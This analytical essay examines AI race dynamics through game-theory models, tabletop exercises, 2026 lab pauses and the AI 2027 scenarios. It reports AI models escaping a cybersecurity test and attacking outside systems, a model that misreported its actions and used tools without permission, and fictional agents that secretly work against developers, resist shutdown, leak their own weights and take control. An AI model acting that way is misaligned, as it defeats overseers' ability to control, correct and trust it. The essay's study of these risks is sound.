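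### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice for each side whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise of restraint would not hold, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it. In a trust problem, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, and races only if it fears that the other will.

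*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same race can be either. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

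When the rival is going at the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust problem if it is smaller. When the rival is accelerating, the country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates, so it always does better to accelerate too.

With invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. One country's payoffs then look like this:

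| | Cost of danger is 1 | Cost of danger is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go at the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

In the left column, a country gains by breaking an agreement (7 instead of 6). In the right column, it loses by doing so (5 instead of 6), but it would still do badly if it were the only one to keep the agreement.

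In the right column, keeping to the normal pace is worthwhile only if the country is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are much more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total military dominance should also expect a race to provoke war, risk loss of control of the system, and give unchecked power to whoever runs it. Mutual restraint is then far better than a race, and they conclude that it could work even if verification were far from perfect. In their illustration, two restrained states get 10 each and two racing states get 1 each, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is only 11 percent sure that its rival will too. The amount of trust a state needs therefore depends on how bad the race is compared with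 being left behind.

In their example of how trust fails, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold off if it were confident enough that China would too.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives an even simpler threshold. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *L*, building while the other side pauses is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Unlike in RAND's model, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, because restraint here means that nobody builds the system and so nobody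 wins. In RAND's model somebody always reaches AGI, and restraint only makes it safer. A treaty to stop therefore removes the temptation to be first for as long as both sides comply, which a treaty to slow down does not. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may personally value winning far more than the nation does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap between the two states and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing none, but a state that races is more likely to win. Let *C* be the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

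*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

where *W* is now the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), *σ* is the uncertainty, and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both behave alike. For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Below that, both race. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, and in between they have a trust problem. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome.

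In an uneven match, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. With a gap of 0.3 and the lower uncertainty, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races unless *C* is above 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. Stafford and colleagues' model has the same desperate laggard.

Roussel and colleagues suggest that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite polls, expert statements and new government institutes as signs that states see a growing cost of losing control. This is fairly weak evidence, because their formula compares that cost with the value of winning, and a government that worries more about catastrophe every year can still race if it also comes to value winning more.

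### Races that unfold over time

In all the trust models so far, each side decides once. In a longer race, rivals can watch each other and respond, which should make restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues find that it does, as long as AGI is far off. In one version, two countries commit to a pace for the whole race and earn something from ordinary AI in each round. In the left column of the table, breaking an agreement gains a country 1. With that gain, if each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, restraint is stable once it earns 0.11 more per round than racing alone does. If the chance is 90 percent, it has to earn 9 more. So an agreement that is easy to keep early on may collapse when AGI is near. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. Its first game ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated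 play and the option of a preemptive strike make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms can go, and any capability beyond it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Under pacing, equally capable firms stay in step with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, which is again a trust problem.

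Suppose two tied firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, safety advances at half the racing speed, and the firms face a constant yearly hazard of disaster once they get ahead of safety. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profit growth falls by 10 percentage points, so both are better off pacing if the hazard is above 10 percent. But that shared benefit alone doesn't make pacing stable, because each firm would still like to pull ahead of the other.

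Restraint in this model depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* warns about information because its teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn to cut corners but not to keep a bargain. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can keep responding to each other looks more realistic for frontier labs, which watch each other's releases every few weeks.

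*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, adjusting the labs' eagerness to win until they race at that speed. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

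Labs in the model race for two reasons. Speeding up improves a lab's chance at the commercial prize, and the lab ignores most of the danger it creates because that danger falls on the other labs. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed from the model. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Safety audits leave the contest in place, so Gan expects them to make labs somewhat safer without slowing them down.

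The common rule would also require labs to stop capability research almost completely. Because compute keeps growing in the model, halving the share that labs devote to capability research delays the end point only from 18 to about 22 months. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, delaying it to 69 months would mean cutting the share from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent. A lab would find that much harder to agree to than a slower pace.

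Competition does not reduce safety in every model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI system bear the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. In this model, competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risk, where most of the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

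### What the actors in these models cannot do

Most of these models leave out things that a player of Intelligence Rising would soon want to do, most obviously bargaining. In the 2013 model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 has a 20 percent chance of success. If it could halve that enmity by promising the laggard enough of the benefits, its safety level would rise to 0.4, doubling its chance of success, and both would gain. But the model keeps enmity fixed and doesn't allow offers. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) does include a bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap between the two competitors is within a certain range.

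Theft is mostly missing too, although it is central to Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project exercise. In the 2013 model, with enmity at 0.5, a theft that cuts the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would also cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, making a disaster more likely even if the thief never catches up. Secrecy usually appears only as a fixed condition. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hide their progress for a set time, but they can't bluff, spy, or show a rival their work to reassure it.

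The sides in the models also stay the same from start to finish. In their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues have seen races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. A single game can move from one kind of race to another. If governments take over their labs, there are fewer teams, but the remaining ones may be far more hostile. In the 2013 model, these two changes have opposite effects on the risk. Going from five teams with enmity 0.5 to two teams with enmity 1 leaves the chance of disaster at 67 percent when every team knows the others' capabilities.

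## Do players cut safety corners when they race?

Players in Intelligence Rising usually cut safety corners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe much the same behaviour from company teams across the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies spent a lot of time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety mattered, while putting most of their own research effort into capability, openly or in secret. Once RTAI was close, they hurried to research the safety technologies they had skipped and urged other teams to help, while already preparing to deploy.

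In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give the number of offers, but the result is too lopsided to be luck. If teams had a one-in-ten chance of accepting for this reason, they would turn down 30 offers in a row only about 4 percent of the time.

Players showed the same habit before the game had an online version. Avin and colleagues noticed in the first structured sessions that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising and when the value of the next one was unclear. In one free-form game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. That game ended in 2035 with AGI already built and sources between 25 and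 75 percent confident that it was safe.

### Why teams leave safety until the end

A capability project can give a team more budget or talent as early as the next turn. Safety research helps mainly at the safety check, when a team deploys RTAI. Suppose a team starts with six units of talent and gains two more each turn (the numbers are invented). Safety work that needs two units takes a third of the team's talent in the first turn but only a seventh in the fifth. If the team knows when the race will end, it is better off delaying safety work.

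Companies often don't know when a race to radically transformative AI (RTAI) is about to start. Somebody publishes a breakthrough, or the facilitator announces one from outside the game, and several companies go for RTAI in the same turn. By then, extra talent may not be enough to make the systems safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a lab may lack the time or the skills to adapt existing safety research to a new kind of system. Other labs may also have kept their safety research secret because publishing it could reveal how to make AI more capable. They conclude that coordination on safety can't wait until the last moment.

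Teams also had good reason to suspect one another. In most games, players privately used the same underhand tactics they publicly criticised in other teams. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. A team that delayed to make its own system safer would therefore still face a rival's hidden project, and perhaps a stolen copy of its own system. Rigorous audits of the labs would have reduced the suspicion, but teams rarely made them a priority.

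Safety research that one team publishes can protect all of them, since a single unsafe system ruins the outcome for everybody. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points but also lowers the chance of winning by 15 points for the team that does it, and that teams care equally about both. No team will do the project alone. If four teams share the work and split that loss equally, each gives up less than 4 points for a benefit of 10.

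This explains why company teams tried to get governments to invest in safety or to coordinate the investment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the companies' behaviour hypocritical, because they cut corners after warning everyone else about the danger. But the warnings may have been sincere. A company that fears an unsafe system has a selfish reason to want safety research and another to want someone else to do it. Its arguments in the negotiation phase are therefore a poor guide to how it will allocate its talent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that labs and states will ever contribute equally, but they still think agreements to share safety research are worth having, even if some parties take advantage of them, as long as someone invests in the research.

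Some of the neglect may have come from confusion. Avin and colleagues saw players become overwhelmed by the number of research options. Some chose at random, some took the first option that looked good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. But company teams also neglected safety in the online version, which has a much simpler technology tree. Confusion therefore probably explains only a small part of the neglect.

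### Players who already knew about the risk

Ignorance of AI risk is an even weaker explanation. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more included at least a couple of people from either group. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many effective altruists work on AI risk. If people like these won't wait when a facilitator offers them the chance, more information about AI risk probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

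But knowledge of the field may also have made players more reckless when playing their roles. They had to act as they thought a company would, and people who worry about AI risk may have a low opinion of AI companies. The facilitators saw players portray companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. Players on the Chinese government team tended to prioritize safe AI, and often put research talent into it or had the Chinese company do so. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many had similar interests, so the role clearly affected how careful they were. This could be because governments and companies have different incentives in the game, or because players have different stereotypes of them.

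Four of the games were run for AI companies, whose staff might have portrayed their own profession more favorably, or more accurately, than other players did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report those games separately.

### Does the last turn make players reckless?

Players of Intelligence Rising don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions, so even people who would be careful in real life might play recklessly.

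The invented odds from the earlier example turn show why. A team's system has a one in two chance of being safe if the team deploys now, and five in six if it waits a turn to finish its safety research. But a rival might deploy first during that turn. If the team cares only about its own success, it should wait as long as the chance of a rival deploying first is below 40 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, waiting raises the team's chance of success from 50 percent to 67 percent.

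If there is no next turn, a team that waits cannot win, so it should deploy even if its system has only a 1 percent chance of being safe. The only reason to hold back is that the players would rather leave the game unfinished with everyone alive, and they get no credit for that in the scoring. Play can in principle continue until somebody builds RTAI, so a patient team might get its extra turn. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe rushed negotiations and conflicts that break out in the closing minutes, which suggests that players feel short of time.

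A real executive would also face consequences that a player doesn't. After a harmful release, customers leave, victims sue, regulators investigate and the board may replace the chief executive. These consequences wouldn't matter if the system killed everyone, but then the executive would die too, which is a risk the player doesn't face.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't explain everything the facilitators saw. Company teams favoured capability well before the end, when they still had turns left in which caution could pay off. In the Paris session that TIME described, no team spent anything on safety one turn before the fatal deployment. A known ending could affect earlier turns as well. If everyone expects everyone else to rush at the end, a good reputation just before the end is worth little, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. This is plausible for the late game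 but less convincing for the opening, when players are still learning the rules.

The missing aftermath also removes some pressures to race. Unlike real labs, players have no investors waiting for a return, no personal fortune in company shares and no staff who might leave for a faster competitor. The game could therefore make players either too cautious or too reckless. A designer could investigate this by comparing ordinary sessions with ones that end at a random turn, or that add a turn after deployment in which companies face lawsuits and elections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no such comparison.

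### When players held back

In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through, perhaps because the danger had become clearer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this might reflect a player's personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. These actors often steered the game towards a safer deployment, but they couldn't guarantee a good ending.

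Players also sometimes paused AI development before anyone reached RTAI, and the facilitators found that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. This is compatible with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because the two decisions come at different times. A group that pauses early never reaches the point where a team has an unsafe system ready and a rival close behind. The teams that do reach it are mostly those that chose to keep going, so their refusal to wait is weak evidence about whether players would have accepted restraint a few turns earlier.

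Early agreement seems to help. Avin and colleagues found that players cooperated on safety more easily when they began early and kept expanding their cooperation, or when they were already inclined to help others. Cooperation was also easier after a major accident, or when players could see an unsafe technology nearing completion. Facing a common threat could even lead players to forgive earlier spying and sabotage. But in some of the later games, governments took strong early measures on AI safety and then turned to other goals.

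Pauses succeed partly because the designers made safety research improve the odds at the safety check. Players who stop to do more of it will therefore tend to get better endings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic". The games show that informed players can agree to pause, but not how much a real pause would improve safety.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

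In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No team's models had done this in the games. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that researchers could test the full cyber risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

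OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back a large training run until 28 August while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It also delayed parts of the release of Astra, a model that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for release. In one set of tests, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

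At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

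So a frontier lab can hold back a finished model while its rivals keep working, and it would be wrong to read the games as a prediction that labs never will. But OpenAI's decision differed from the players' in several ways. First, its researchers had test results for the model and could compare them with the previous model's. In Intelligence Rising, teams commit themselves before they roll the dice. Players who knew that their roll would fail would presumably wait too. We can therefore learn more from the games about how people gamble on an uncertain system than about whether they would release one that had just failed its tests.

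OpenAI also had much less to lose than a team close to RTAI. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI gave up the release but kept the research behind it. Zeff reports that it planned to focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The August training pause more closely resembles a pause in the game because it slowed the development of new capabilities, but it applied to only some of the company's work.

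The company was under outside pressure as well. Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, just over a week before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, according to TechSpot. The September decision became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A team on its last turn faces no pressure from senators or future shareholders, so the case gives the last-turn objection some support. But we can't tell from it how much each pressure mattered, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without any of them.

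In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's precautions from training to deployment and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The games give some reason to be cautious when a company describes its own restraint. A facilitator can compare a team's promises with how it allocates talent, but outsiders can't easily do that with OpenAI. *Path to Astra* doesn't say what share of the company's staff or compute goes to safety.

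Like the company teams in the games, OpenAI has looked to governments for help. Its paper on democratic governance proposes collective action by frontier labs and government measures to monitor the labs and change their incentives. In the games, companies often wanted governments to take on the burden of safety so that the companies could keep racing. OpenAI, however, asked for measures that would also slow its own work, and it had already paused some training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab can fall behind by holding back alone.

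OpenAI's written policy had reflected that fear of losing ground for some time. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In the games, teams usually cut corners in secret, so a public announcement would at least be an improvement.

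### Anthropic's choice not to pause alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics still held this against it in November, according to The Next Web. In August, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic rejected the idea of slowing down, arguing that its existing precautions were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

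Anthropic is acting a lot like a company team that argues for restraint by everyone but avoids holding back alone. A lab in a trust problem would also act this way if it doubted that its rivals would slow down. Neither reading means that Anthropic is reckless. Dropping a promise to pause is different from deploying a system that has failed its safety tests. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were adequate, and if they were, it was not cutting corners.

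The two labs were competing in the same market and both were preparing to sell shares, but in August OpenAI paused some of its work and the other lab saw no need to. Competition alone can't explain that difference. OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own models and to early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous. To reproduce this, a game would have to give each team its own test results before deciding whether to deploy.

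## How much is a narrow lead worth?

A developer that pauses gives up some of its lead, so how much pausing hurts it depends on what it could have done with that lead. Players and scenario authors use a lead in three ways. Some try to win outright by building a system so powerful that no rival can respond. Others use the time for safety work while rivals catch up. A lead can also be used to bargain, because a rival that expects to lose has more reason to accept terms. These uses conflict, since a developer that uses its whole lead for testing has nothing left to bargain with.

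### Ties, thefts and attacks in Intelligence Rising

Few teams in Intelligence Rising kept a lead for long. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that several teams often reached RTAI on the same final turn. Each then had to pass its own safety check, so a tie made a bad ending more likely. If each system has a five-in-six chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending is 83 percent with one deployment, 69 percent with two and 58 percent with three.

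The length of the game's turns probably causes some of these ties. Each turn covers two years, so a company that is six months ahead often deploys in the same turn as its rival. In reality, it could do a lot with those six months. Shorter turns would produce fewer ties from the same leads.

Theft of model weights or research secrets could erase a lead within a single turn, and victims often learned only near the end of the game that their earlier successes might not matter. The facilitators were surprised by how often one bloc led in AI research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. The rules may explain this, because a team that has fallen behind in research can put its budget into cyber power instead and may need only one successful theft to erase the lead. After a theft on the last turn, the blocs sometimes escalated and sometimes negotiated. In other games nobody responded,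 and both sides rolled for safety.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader. In one typical case, China and Tencent learned that Alphabet was pursuing RTAI and launched a cyber operation to halt the project or steal it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think runners-up felt justified because, without a treaty protecting their autonomy, a rival's RTAI looked like a threat to their existence. These attacks ruined some games in which the leader had worked hard on safety. Military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, deprived teams of their researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a reason to deploy in a hurry. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to get compute, and seized the island's chip factories, which slowed American companies but did not stop them.

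The AI Futures Project reports a similar pattern from its own exercise. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war.

Players face milder consequences for attacking than real states do, though, so the objection that players act recklessly in final turns applies to attacks at least as much as to unsafe deployment. It applies less to theft, because states already steal secrets in peacetime and usually avoid serious consequences when caught.

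### Two months ahead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* begins with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. China's spies expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering.

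In Intelligence Rising, a theft like this can let the thief catch up with its victim. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the thief stays behind because it also needs chips to run and improve what it has stolen. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. By August the main Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is larger than it sounds, because by this point AI does most of the research. It multiplies the pace of progress by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent. At those rates, OpenBrain does 50 months' worth of ordinary research in two months, and DeepCent would need five months to repeat it.

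In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it and return to an older model. But the evidence is circumstantial, and company leaders fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide. The scenario then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the authors apparently thought the decision could go either way.

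If OpenBrain races on, its lead grows to three months. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. They don't want to bargain because they are ahead, even though their bargaining position has never been better. The misaligned AIs gradually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030.

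If OpenBrain slows down, it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can mostly follow. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain's lead is gone. OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028 because the President has used emergency powers to move most of the compute of five trailing American companies to it, giving it five times as much as DeepCent.

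OpenBrain can pause and give up its lead in capability because it would still have its lead in compute. DeepCent, which has no such advantage, suspects that its own model is misaligned too but can't slow down without falling further behind. It settles for a quick safety method that doesn't hurt performance, and the method fails.

The compute advantage also leads China to consider going to war unless it gets a mutual slowdown, because it fears that the gap will become impossible to close. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario concludes more generally that such a race ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". In the slowdown ending, the result is a deal in which the American AI gives its weaker Chinese counterpart some resources in deep space in exchange for cooperation.

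### One month ahead of two rivals

A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain much closer competition. Two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. The scenario also changes other assumptions. Agent-4 can resist being shut down, alignment is slightly easier and the US government reacts more competently, so readers can't attribute the different ending to the smaller lead alone.

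A one-month gap makes every American company reluctant to slow down, even while China is far behind. It also pushes them to release powerful models early, because they need revenue and investors. When a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital, the public and the government become alarmed sooner than they would have if the companies had not released their models.

OpenBrain leads in this scenario, but it isn't the most careful company. It devotes just 3 percent of its compute to safety, while Elaris devotes 7 percent and NeuroMorph goes from 4 to 9 percent after the deaths. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead allows for more safety (*D*/*e*). OpenBrain devotes the same 3 percent in *AI 2027*, where it has no close American rival, so this scenario's author puts little weight on the extra pressure to race.

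One benefit of close rivals is that they give the government a fallback. When it concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, it can order a shutdown and rely on Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy and isn't far behind. Having three companies at the frontier raises both the chance that one gets safety right and the chance that one gets it badly wrong, and the author is unsure which matters more.

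The United States loses its six-month lead over China through theft. Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers copy its weights, and by November China is ahead for the first time. The United States concentrates its compute at Elaris to catch up. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just retaken a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore the warning, but its own AI persuades it to accept a treaty that at first shuts down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

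Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, finds this sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. This gives the sequence some support, but the same group designed the exercises, and its members helped choose what happens in the scenario.

### Is a bigger lead safer?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it is, at least between countries. It describes two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models (distillation), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind or level.

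Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. A long lead would give democracies time to set rules. It would also give the United States more leverage over Beijing, so Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. *AI 2027* only partly fits that view, because China offers concessions but the United States refuses them.

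Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The argument's main weakness is that it addresses only the gap between the US and China. In Anthropic's favourable future, several American labs still share the frontier, and nothing keeps them from rushing to beat one another, as OpenBrain and its rivals do. Anthropic's best reply is probably that a government can regulate its own companies more easily when it isn't worried about losing to a foreign one. That is plausible, but the government would also have to be willing to regulate, and in the games, government teams were usually slow to act even when they had the opportunity.

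Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a large and visible lead has a more direct problem, which is that it invites sabotage. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has two reasons to interfere: the rival may succeed and dominate it, or may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The state can start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none can safely rush to build superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Some critics accuse them of recommending such attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing what states would do.

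Anthropic predicts the opposite reaction. In the favourable future it describes, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression, and better AI helps defenders fix the security holes an attacker would need.

Some invented numbers help to compare the two predictions. Suppose a rival counts the leader's victory as a loss of 10 and the consequences of attacking as a loss of 4, and an attack would halve the leader's chance of finishing first. If the leader has a 60 percent chance, attacking saves the rival 3 on average, which is less than the 4 it would lose by attacking. If the leader has pulled ahead to a 95 percent chance, attacking saves 4.75, so the rival attacks, which is the danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But if the longer lead also improves the leader's defences so much that an attack cuts its chance by only a fifth, attacking saves just 1.9 and the rival holds back, as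 Anthropic expects. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a leader's defences improve faster than its rival's fear grows. A credible promise to respect the rival's autonomy would also make an attack less attractive. If it reduced the rival's loss from 10 to 5, an attack that halved the leader's 95 percent chance would save only about 2.4.

Good defences can also make the confrontation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides down, but points out that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, missiles are the only threat left. A leader that protects itself perfectly against theft might therefore force its rival to choose between bombing and giving in. This danger is greatest while the leader is still pulling ahead, before its lead is big enough to deter anyone.

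The scenarios provide little independent evidence for the theory. *AI 2027* refers to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument at the point where China considers war, so it was written with the theory in mind. The runner-up attacks in Intelligence Rising are better evidence, since facilitators saw them in games played before the theory was published in 2025.

One alternative is to depend less on being first. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a proposal by David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND that the United States prepare both for an attack on its AI projects and for a rival that gains a military advantage from AI. Another is to trade away the lead, as in the "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes.

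### How far ahead are the leaders in late 2026?

On an index of overall capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of 4 months behind closed ones, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

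Estimates in percentages make the race look closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10–15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. But at the end of November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

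These figures can all be right. A gap of 3 percent might take two weeks or a year to close, depending on how hard the last few points are. The date of the measurement matters too, because one strong release can shrink the gap for a few weeks without changing how fast either side is improving. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, gives separate figures for the gap just after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and for the longer trend. The trend is more useful for predicting who will reach some future system first.

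The gap between the leading American labs is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes a one-month gap because several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. Public comparisons can't settle the matter because they cover only released models, and labs may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. If one lab waits three months and another waits one, the first may look two months behind when the two are level. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back to use it for research, and hardly anyone outside the company knows how far ahead OpenBrain is.

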